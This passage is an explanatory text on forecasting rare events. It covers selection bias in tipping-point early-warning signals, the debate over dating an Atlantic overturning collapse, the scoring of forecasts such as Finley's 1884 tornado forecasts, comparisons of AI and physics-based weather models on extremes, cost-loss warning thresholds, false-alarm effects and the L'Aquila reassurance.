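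Selection could explain much of this gap. Suppose an indicator is useless and rises before 40% of collapses by chance. If 100 teams each study one known collapse, 40 of them will find a signal. Suppose journals publish 90% of those 40 results but only 20% of the 60 failures. Readers will see 36 successes and 12 failures, and conclude that the indicator works 75% of the time. A team that tries three independent indicators of this kind also has a 78% chance of seeing at least one rise.

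Dakos and colleagues also suspect such effects. They point out that journals favour significant results and that most studies looked back at a change researchers already knew about. Many of the remaining successes came from simple systems or laboratory experiments, where the signals have the best chance of working. The results for different indicators fit this suspicion. The review covered 65 indicators, 44 of which appeared only once. Rarely used indicators tended to have good results, while the most used, variance and autocorrelation, had every kind of result. The review also counted a paper as a success if it identified a warning, even without a comparison with similar systems that stayed stable.

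Selection can also make the signals look worse than they are. O'Brien and colleagues applied them to many kinds of plankton without knowing which ones should slow down, and a complex system often slows in only one combination of its variables. A specialist who knew the lake might do better. But early-warning signals were appealing because they were supposed to work without such knowledge, and the long-term records are the fairer test of that use.

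### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose only one innocent person in 10,000 would match the blood at a crime scene. In a city of a million people, about 100 innocent people would match. A prosecutor who tells the jury that a defendant who matches has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent has confused the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that someone who matches is innocent.

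Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings argued in 2012 that tipping-point researchers make a similar mistake when they study only systems that collapsed. They simulated systems whose stability never changed and picked out the runs that had tipped by chance. The usual indicators of declining stability rose in these runs more often than they should have.

A ball in a bowl shows why. A ball that escapes has usually drifted up the side after several pushes in the same direction and lingered near the rim, where the slope is gentle. Its last recorded positions are therefore unusually far from the bottom and unusually similar to one another, which raises both variance and autocorrelation. In many other runs, the ball drifts up the same way and rolls back, but a researcher who studies only collapses never sees those runs. A lake's sediment record has this weakness if researchers chose the lake because it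 had turned murky, however clear the signal. Experiments that include an untreated lake for comparison largely avoid the problem, because the researchers choose which lake to disturb before anything has collapsed.

### Real signals with no tipping point

Even a real loss of stability does not always lead to a tipping point. Rietkerk and colleagues ran two versions of a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, one in which the salt feedback that sustains the flow was strong and one in which it was weak. As fresh water increased, the circulation collapsed abruptly in the first version, but in the second it declined smoothly and could recover. Variance, autocorrelation and a direct estimate of the recovery rate all gave significant warnings in both versions.

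The researchers compare a signal to a car alarm. A burglar will probably set it off, but so will thunder or a passing lorry, and both are more common than burglars.

They work through an example with the same model. Suppose an indicator rises with a Kendall's tau of 0.3, which is statistically significant against a record of constant stability. In their simulations, a trend of this size was about five times as common in the version without a tipping point, so the likelihood ratio was 0.191. Suppose experts had also thought a smooth decline twice as likely as a tipping point before they saw the data. The odds of an approaching tipping point are then

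0.5 × 0.191 = 0.0955

which is a probability of 0.0955 / 1.0955, or 8.7%. The signal has lowered the probability from 33%, although someone who misread its significance might have taken it as 95% certainty of a collapse. Rietkerk and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and they say nothing about the real Atlantic. The example does show that a significance test against random fluctuations answers the wrong question when a smooth decline is a serious possibility.

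Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals although they have no critical transition. By contrast, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple ecological models that collapse without any rise in the most common indicators.

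### Signals that come from the data

A change in how people measure a system can look like a change in the system. Rietkerk and colleagues showed this with random numbers. When they filled the gaps between readings that became more frequent over time, variance rose and autocorrelation fell. When they averaged a growing number of records, autocorrelation rose and variance fell. An analyst who required both indicators to rise together would have avoided a false alarm in each case.

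That check does not always work. Layers of refrozen meltwater in an ice core record only the summers that were warm enough to melt snow. In a simulation of such a record, a steady warming trend made both variance and autocorrelation rise. The ocean data set EN4 has a related problem. Its makers fill gaps with the average for 1971–2000, so the early decades, which have few measurements, look too steady. Both indicators can then rise later because ships and buoys took more readings.

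Maps of early-warning signals can also mislead because neighbouring places warm and cool together, so a false signal in one place tends to appear across a whole region. Rietkerk and colleagues calculated the indicators at every point of a simulated climate from 1120 to 1270, a period that includes the huge eruption of the Samalas volcano in 1257. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20% of the Earth's surface and variance over 24%. If places varied independently, one might expect 5% by chance. After allowing for the links between neighbouring places, the researchers found that the share would have to exceed 30% to be distinguishable from chance.

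### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The debate over the Atlantic circulation involves all these difficulties. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate from observations when the circulation would tip. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, so they instead used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 south of Greenland, where a weaker current brings less heat. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the average temperature of the world's oceans.

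Variance and autocorrelation in this record left their normal range around 1970. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then fitted an equation for a system approaching a tipping point, much like the one with the rising pressure m, and assumed that the pressure had risen at a constant rate since 1924. They extended this trend to estimate the year when the stable state would disappear.

Scimex covered the result in *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, which reported that the circulation might shut down "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095". In *Author Correction* (2025), Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledged an error in their code. The corrected estimate is 2065, eight years later than the original, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. Neither range sets a latest possible date, although the news report implied that 2095 was one.

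The estimate depends on how many times one subtracts the global average temperature:

| Global average subtracted | Estimated year of tipping | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prefer the second row because it best matches a more direct estimate of the current between 1957 and 2004. Earlier researchers had used the first. Choosing between them changes the estimated date by 58 years, which is more than the gap between the central estimate and either end of the published range.

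Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, had already shown a much larger problem than a coding error. The method assumes that a tipping point exists and estimates only when it will be reached. They applied it to 10,000 simulated records with a downward trend and increasingly persistent noise, all from a system that cannot tip, and it gave a date for a collapse every time.

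They then repeated the analysis with other records of the Atlantic. Calculating the same index from a different set of sea temperatures moved the estimated date from this century to after 3000. Using another common index of the circulation moved it beyond 4700 in one data set. When they allowed for measurement errors in a third data set, the estimates spanned several thousand years, and in some cases almost a quarter of them were "never".

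Part of the difference comes from how each data set fills its gaps. HadISST, which Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, shrinks fluctuations towards zero where early ships took few measurements, so its variance grows as coverage improves. The dating method relies on variance, and of the data sets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only HadISST had a variance that rose throughout the period.

The equation also leaves out slow natural swings, which can look like a trend towards collapse. In the version fitted to the Atlantic, the effect of a disturbance fades within a few months, whereas in detailed climate models the circulation varies most over periods of 5 to 100 years. When other researchers applied the method to a simulated collapse in a complex climate model, most 150-year stretches of data, about the length of the real record, failed to give an accurate date. Finally, the straight-line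 assumption has to hold in the future. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that the warming effect of carbon dioxide would keep growing in a straight line only if emissions followed an extreme scenario with no climate policy.

These objections are convincing, and the correction doesn't resolve any of them. The published range accounts for random fluctuations within one model fitted to one record, but most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of model and record.

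Ben-Yami and colleagues still defend a weaker claim, that the circulation is less stable than it was, which doesn't depend on a predicted date or a particular equation. Their earlier analysis of several indices and data sets found that recovery had slowed significantly, though by very different amounts. But a smooth decline could produce the same slowing, and part of the signal may come from the subpolar gyre, a rotating current south of Greenland that might have its own tipping point. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* (2025) reports two episodes of lost stability, based on the shells of clams and other bivalves, but the overturning circulation did not collapse after the first.

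The record is also short for such a slow system. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) tested the signals on a collapse in a full climate model. The signals gave up to 250 years of warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

### What simulations and expert judgement add

Because statistical signals need such long records, some researchers look for physical changes that come before a collapse in a detailed model. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) and found that variance and autocorrelation gave different answers depending on which stretch of the run they analysed. They proposed instead using the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across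 the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the collapse. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggest that this amount is moving toward such a minimum. Rietkerk and colleagues reply that researchers also need to know how often the same change happens in simulations without a collapse.

The Gulf Stream may offer a faster indicator. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) slowly added fresh water to a global ocean model detailed enough to simulate the Gulf Stream realistically. Off the US east coast, the current moved 133 km north over 392 simulated years and then jumped another 219 km in two years. The circulation began to collapse 25 years after the jump.

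Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream at the same longitude moved north by about 18 km a decade from 1993 to 2024. The jump and the 25 years come only from the simulation. The observed drift is a weak signal by itself, because natural variability made the simulated current drift at a similar rate several centuries before its collapse. But the simulated current was further south then, and the real one has recently reached about the latitude from which the simulated one jumped.

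Van Westen and Dijkstra warn that the delay would probably be different in the real Atlantic. They had only one model of this kind in which the circulation collapsed, and its winds could not respond to the ocean. But their signal would be easier to spot than a rise in variance, since anyone could see a 200 km jump in satellite data within a few years. They expect such a jump in the coming decades if the circulation is approaching a tipping point.

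A newer simulation raises a problem for any warning signal that assumes slow change. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), the Atlantic circulation stayed stable up to 5.5°C of global warming when carbon dioxide rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when carbon dioxide rose faster. If the real Atlantic behaves this way, the speed of warming matters as much as the amount, and the usual indicators may come too late, as in other cases of rate-induced tipping.

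Expert assessments weigh such simulations together with other evidence. A current estimate of the warming that would trigger a collapse is 4°C, but the range of 1.4 to 8°C is too wide to rule out much. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) notes that climate models consistently project a weakening of the circulation until 2100. None of the models behind the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century. The panel nevertheless lowered its confidence that one will not happen from high to medium. One reason for caution is that the models may make the circulation more stable than it is.

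The evidence for further weakening is therefore much stronger than for any date of collapse. The statistical signals add some evidence that the North Atlantic has become less stable, but they cannot show whether a tipping point lies ahead. A collapse could still be disastrous enough to justify action even if it is unlikely.

### Building a better test

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is spending £81 million over five years on a programme called Forecasting Tipping Points. Its 27 teams are working towards an early-warning system for the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre. Some are developing instruments that can survive in the ice and the ocean, and others are working on models and statistical methods.

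Having both groups in one programme makes a blind test possible. One team could simulate many possible futures of the gyre, some with a collapse and some with only a gradual decline. It would give other teams only the measurements that real instruments would have made, including gaps, errors and changes of equipment. Those teams would say which simulations were heading for a collapse before they learned the answers. This would show how often each signal raises a false alarm, and whether a few more moorings or a longer record would make the signal more reliable. The Tipping Point Model Intercomparison Project, an international effort that Rietkerk and colleagues describe, could supply simulations from several models, so that a method could not succeed by fitting the peculiarities of a single model.

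Teams could also use the new instruments to test their methods on the real ocean. They could publish forecasts of measurable changes, such as how quickly the gyre will recover after an unusually cold winter, and check them within a few years. Earthquake researchers already test their models on future events this way. A correct forecast would show that a method measures stability well, but not that the method can detect an approaching collapse, because the gyre is unlikely to tip during a five-year programme.

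## Scoring forecasts of events that seldom happen

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began to forecast tornadoes. Usually twice a day, he stated for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States whether the coming hours were favourable for tornadoes. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were right. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results for March to May, counting "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado:

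| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published his results, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

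The percentage is high because nearly all the cases were easy. Two other measures leave out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 of 51, or 55%. The false-alarm ratio is the share of his tornado forecasts that were wrong, 72 of 100. Some of those 72 may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley warned that his reports were incomplete.

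A forecaster can always raise the hit rate by forecasting more tornadoes, so Gilbert proposed a single score that also counts false alarms and allows for luck. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would have been hits. Gilbert subtracted these from the hits and from the number of occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both:

(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216

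A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who guesses at random or never forecasts a tornado scores 0.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the hit rate and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had forecast a tornado. This gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. One would expect a table like Finley's if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and someone guessing at random had made the rest.

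Peirce's score can show that a forecaster has improved while Gilbert's shows a decline. If Finley had forecast 400 tornadoes and caught 45 of the 51 that occurred, Peirce's score would have risen to 0.75 and Gilbert's would have fallen to 0.09. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a guide from an Australian research centre, explains that Peirce's score approaches the hit rate when events are rare, because the many quiet days keep the penalty for false alarms small.

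### Scores for probabilities

Finley's forecasts did contain information, since a tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but only 0.85% of the others. Forecasters need probabilities to express these risks, rather than a yes or no.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. Suppose the true chance is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score, where lower is better, is

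q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

If the difference were not squared, the score would reward forecasters for misstating the probability. When the true chance of rain is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected absolute difference of 0.42, while one who says 0% has a better score of 0.30. Earthquake researchers made a subtler mistake of this kind when they ranked some forecasts with a score based on betting. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that this score is generally not proper.

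If we read Finley's forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, their Brier score is 0.034. Forecasting the base rate of 1.8% every time would have scored 0.018, which is much better. If Finley had said 28% and 0.85% instead, he would have scored 0.015 and beaten the base rate by 14%. That figure is slightly too high, because the two percentages are calculated from the same three months of forecasts that they are scored on.

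*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that the Brier score is low for any very rare event. Even a score as low as 0.018 then takes no skill to achieve, so a comparison with the base rate is necessary.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 1% scores 4.6 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. This score is also proper, but a forecaster who always says zero gets an infinite score if the event happens, whereas the Brier score stays finite. The table gives the expected scores when the true chance is 1%.

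| Forecast every time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.00998 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.00990 | 0.056 |
| 2% | 0.01000 | 0.059 |
| 3% | 0.01030 | 0.065 |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecast of zero gets the same Brier score on average as a forecast of 2%, and a better one than a forecast of 3%. Serafini and colleagues note that, for rare events in general, zero scores better than any forecast of more than twice the true chance. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who always says zero gets an infinitely bad score the first time the event happens.

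Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score for this reason. He has a good case where the probabilities are very small and a missed event would be disastrous. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) also prefers the logarithmic score for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. But this sensitivity also means that one event can decide a whole comparison. A raw ensemble of 50 runs gives a storm a probability of 0% if no run contains it, and a single storm missed this way would ruin the score of an otherwise useful system. Anyone who uses the logarithmic score should first replace such zeros with small probabilities.

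### Why calibration is hard to check in the tail

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, since a forecaster who gives the base rate every day is also calibrated.

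Rare events seldom happen often enough for us to check whether the forecast probabilities were right. If a forecaster says 1% on 300 occasions and that probability is correct, we expect three events. If the true chance were 2%, we would expect six, but there would still be a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer.

A forecast can badly misstate the chance of a rare event with almost no effect on its average score. Suppose two forecasts are identical except that one gives a disastrous rainfall a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 10,000. If the higher figure is right, their expected Brier scores for that rainfall differ by less than a millionth. More generally, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of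 probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using several scores together does not help.

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, by testing whether values exceed a high threshold as often, and by as much, as the forecasts imply. They used this check to compare ways of correcting the European ensemble, with 81,548 one-day rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe. A method based on a thin-tailed distribution had an average score about 1% better than one based on the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. But it gave too little probability to heavy rain, while the GEV method was much closer, so choosing by average score would have meant using the worse method for flood warnings.

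The highest threshold in the study was only 15 mm, and about one reading in 200 exceeded it. The GEV method also failed some of the formal tests, but those tests indicate faults too easily because they treat every case as independent, even though one storm can bring rain to many stations.

### How many years it takes to tell 1% from 2%

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1% a year. One forecaster says 1%, another says 2%, and at the start we think either equally likely to be right. Each year without a flood multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. Each flood halves them. On average, the logarithm of the odds grows each year by

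0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) = 0.00312

which is also the difference between the two forecasters' expected logarithmic scores. To reach odds of 20 to 1 takes, in expectation, ln 20 / 0.00312 = 960 years at one site, or 960 independent site-years. About ten floods would occur in that time. With bad luck it takes longer, because there is about a one in six chance of 13 or more floods, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 or lower.

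A more sophisticated score would not help much. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their total logarithmic scores over all the cases. Faster progress requires more data, which researchers usually get by pooling data from several places or including smaller events.

With 100 independent rivers, collecting 960 site-years takes less than ten years. But rivers in one region often flood together. If the yearly outcomes at any two of the 100 sites have a correlation of 0.1, the sites provide about as much information on the flood rate as nine independent ones, and the test takes about a century. Pooling can also hide errors that cancel. A forecaster who says 2% in the mountains and 0% on the plains looks calibrated overall if the true chance is 1% in both, so the forecasts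 also need to be checked within each group of sites.

Forecasts of smaller events can be tested sooner because those events are more common. Telling a yearly chance of 10% from one of 20% takes about 82 site-years. Applying that result to the 100-year flood assumes that a forecaster who is right about moderate floods is also right about large ones. This kind of assumption can fail badly. The AI weather model trained without strong cyclones forecast weaker storms as well as the other versions did, but it failed on strong ones. Prospective earthquake tests depend on the same assumption, because nearly all the earthquakes in them are moderate.

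### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, newspapers praised the economists who had foreseen it. Lerch and colleagues show that judging forecasts only after disasters favours forecasters who always predict one, a problem they call the forecaster's dilemma. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters have an incentive to predict disaster, because they get the credit if it happens and nobody checks the forecast if it does not.

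Lerch and colleagues show this with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster forecasts the predictable part, another always forecasts 0, and an "extremist" forecasts the predictable part plus 2.5.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
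|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome in the top 5% usually had a high predictable part and a lot of luck, which an honest forecaster cannot include. As a result, the ideal forecast averages only 0.67 when the outcome is 2. The effect weakens as events become more predictable, so it should distort comparisons of earthquake forecasts more than comparisons of next-day temperature forecasts.

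Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in real forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

### Judging extremes without the dilemma

One remedy is to score every case but give weight only to high values. For a threshold of 35°C, the researcher calculates the Brier score for the chance of exceeding 35°C, 36°C and every other level above the threshold, then adds them up. A forecaster who regularly gives 40°C a high chance gets a worse score on every mild day. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 on a measure of this kind, where lower is better.

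Weighted scores still need extreme events in the data. If no observation passes the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the lowest probability scores best, so forecasters can again do well by always giving them a probability of zero.

The other remedy is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. If a calibrated forecaster predicts 40°C on ten days, those days should average 40°C, while the days on which an extremist predicts 40°C will be much cooler on average. Zhang and colleagues used this check when comparing AI models with HRES, the European Centre's physics-based model. They kept only the cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still had smaller errors. However, this excludes every case in which only one of the two models forecast a record, so it misses most of the difference in how readily they predict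 records.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined that difference for 2022, using the same data to check all the models. These are their results for heat records over land, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead combined:

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
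|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did best when the researchers scored only the days on which a record occurred. At longer lead times, it did worst under a weighted squared error that covered every day. Both scoring methods treat false alarms and misses unequally. The first ignores false alarms, and the second can penalise them three times as heavily as misses of the same size.

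The researchers also separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, much as one can read Finley's forecast of "tornado" as a 28% chance of one. By this measure, the models' forecasts contained about the same amount of information on records, although Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar correction to forecasts for 2020 and found that GraphCast did better than HRES on every kind of record tested. But it fitted the correction to the same year it scored, so the result measures how much a forecaster could potentially learn from each model.

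HRES catches more record-breaking events than AI models do, but it also raises more false alarms. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that it forecasts these events better, and which model is preferable depends on how much harm a miss would do to the user. Loveday and Hertneky (2025) likewise conclude in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* that no single measure can cover all the ways people use weather models.

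### A checklist for claims of successful prediction

Most claims of successful prediction come without a table like Finley's. Four checks will catch many of the bad ones:

1. The forecaster published the prediction before the event. A pattern that someone finds in old data afterwards still needs a test on new events.
2. The prediction gave a place, a period and a size. Some earthquake tests divide a region into squares of 0.1 degrees and steps of 0.1 in magnitude, so nobody can argue later about what counts as a success.
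3. It did better than a base-rate forecast. The world has about 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year, so a prediction of one somewhere next month will come true about three times in four.
4. Someone has counted the failures, including those of other forecasters. If 50 people each predict a market crash in a different one of the next 50 quarters and one crash comes, one of them will have named the exact quarter by luck.

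## Deciding when to warn

Someone has to decide how likely an event must be before a warning goes out. The usual starting point is the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of protection with the loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L if the event happens. Someone who protects pays C every time. Someone who does not protect loses L with probability p, which averages pL. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when

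p > C/L

If moving the stock out of a warehouse costs 1 and a flood would destroy stock worth 20, the threshold for moving it is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of flooding. Over 100 days that each have a 5% chance of flooding, moving the stock every time costs 100, and leaving it costs an average of 5 × 20 = 100. At any higher chance, moving it is cheaper. When the chance is only just above 5%, about 19 warnings in 20 are followed by no flood, but the owner is still right to act on all of them.

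*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, a response costs $60. If a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms could then be false.

The rule also shows when a poor detector is worth having. In the earlier example of a rare event, only 1.8% of alarms were right. Acting on such alarms is still worthwhile for anyone whose protection costs less than about 1/56 of the loss, which might justify closing a floodgate but not evacuating a city.

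### What the rule leaves out

People face different costs if they act on a warning and different losses if they don't. A farmer who can easily move his cattle might act on a 2% chance of the event, while a factory manager who would lose a day's output might wait for 30%. A single public warning sets the same threshold for both. Roulston and Smith want forecasters to publish probabilities so that each user can apply his own threshold.

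The rule minimizes the average loss, but a user may worry more about an unusually bad month. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the user accepts false alarms on about 8% of quiet days, and the system then catches just under half of the events. To limit the damage in a bad month, the user should accept false alarms on 23% of quiet days, which raises the share of events caught to about three-quarters.

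A family that evacuates unnecessarily can return home, but some losses, such as deaths by drowning, are irreversible. An official can account for this by making L very large, but the threshold then depends on a judgement about the value of a life, and meteorologists have no special authority to make that judgement.

Another option is to wait for the next forecast. Suppose the chance of a flood is 10% today, and tomorrow's forecast will either raise it to 50% or lower it to zero. If protection costs C = 1 and an unprotected flood causes a loss of L = 20, acting today costs 1. Waiting costs only 0.2 on average, because there is a one in five chance of having to act tomorrow. But if tomorrow is too late to act, waiting costs 10% × 20 = 2 on average. The best choice therefore depends on how long protection takes as well as on the probability of a flood.

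Finally, the person who decides whether to warn may not be the one who bears the losses. A mayor is held responsible for lost business after ordering an evacuation, but may be held responsible for deaths if they don't order one. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that missed eruptions do lasting damage to trust. People later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in Guadeloupe justified, although the feared eruption never came, while failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and at Ontake drew years of criticism.

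### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

If false alarms make people stop listening, a low threshold could do more harm than good. Researchers have studied this mostly with tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter found the largest effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, they compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, with other factors held constant. However, they did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

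For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings and asked what they had done. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 2% lower for each additional percentage point in the county's false-alarm ratio. Yet residents did not seem to know the ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a ratio above 50%.

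Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States across four online surveys and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. On average, participants guessed that 39% of warnings were false, and those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted.

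Both studies are weak tests of the effect of false alarms. Only 11% of the people Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part. They also surveyed one county for each event, so their false-alarm ratio took at most 17 different values, and other differences between the storms could look like an effect of false alarms. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, the average county ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false, so the data allow little comparison between high and low ratios.

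Studies of floods in Japan also disagree about whether perceived false alarms discourage people from acting. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*. People who believed that false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but their beliefs were unrelated to the actual share of warnings that were false. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found that such beliefs had no significant effect on what 419 residents of Chiba did during a storm in 2023, although a sample of that size could miss a modest effect.

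Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the US National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to future warnings. An agency that raises its warning threshold to protect its credibility may therefore lose some of it by missing more events.

Roulston and Smith calculated how far a forecaster should raise the threshold if false alarms do reduce compliance. In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. When protection is cheap, the best threshold is 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used at the time for early warnings of severe weather. But when high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the expected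 cost by less than 5%. Roulston and Smith chose the compliance formula for its simplicity and did not base it on measurements.

A rough calculation shows how far false alarms must reduce compliance before a high warning threshold protects more people than a low one. Suppose a high threshold catches six floods in ten and 60% of people obey the warnings. It then protects 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of those in danger. A low threshold that catches nine floods in ten protects more people unless compliance falls below 40%, since 0.9 × 0.4 is also 36%. Suppose the low threshold also raises the false-alarm ratio by 25 percentage points. According to Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, compliance would fall from 60% to about 48%, so the low threshold would still protect more people. Under their steeper estimate for taking shelter, compliance would fall to about 31%, and the high threshold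 would protect more.

The evidence is not enough to tell which estimate is more accurate. It suggests that lowering the false-alarm ratio may not change behaviour much by itself, because people's beliefs about the ratio hardly follow the actual one. In Kyushu, these beliefs had less effect on people who felt positive about false alarms. Explaining after a false alarm why the warning was reasonable might therefore help more than issuing fewer warnings, and it would not cause any missed events.

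### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In early 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, said radon measurements pointed to a large earthquake coming, and his claims frightened people. On 30 March, a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck. The next day, Italy's Civil Protection Department convened the Major Risks Commission, a group of leading experts, in L'Aquila.

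The experts considered a large earthquake unlikely but said that nobody could rule it out. But in a television interview before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had said that the situation was favourable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy, and he had agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. This was wrong, because small earthquakes make a large one more likely, and it would take about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.

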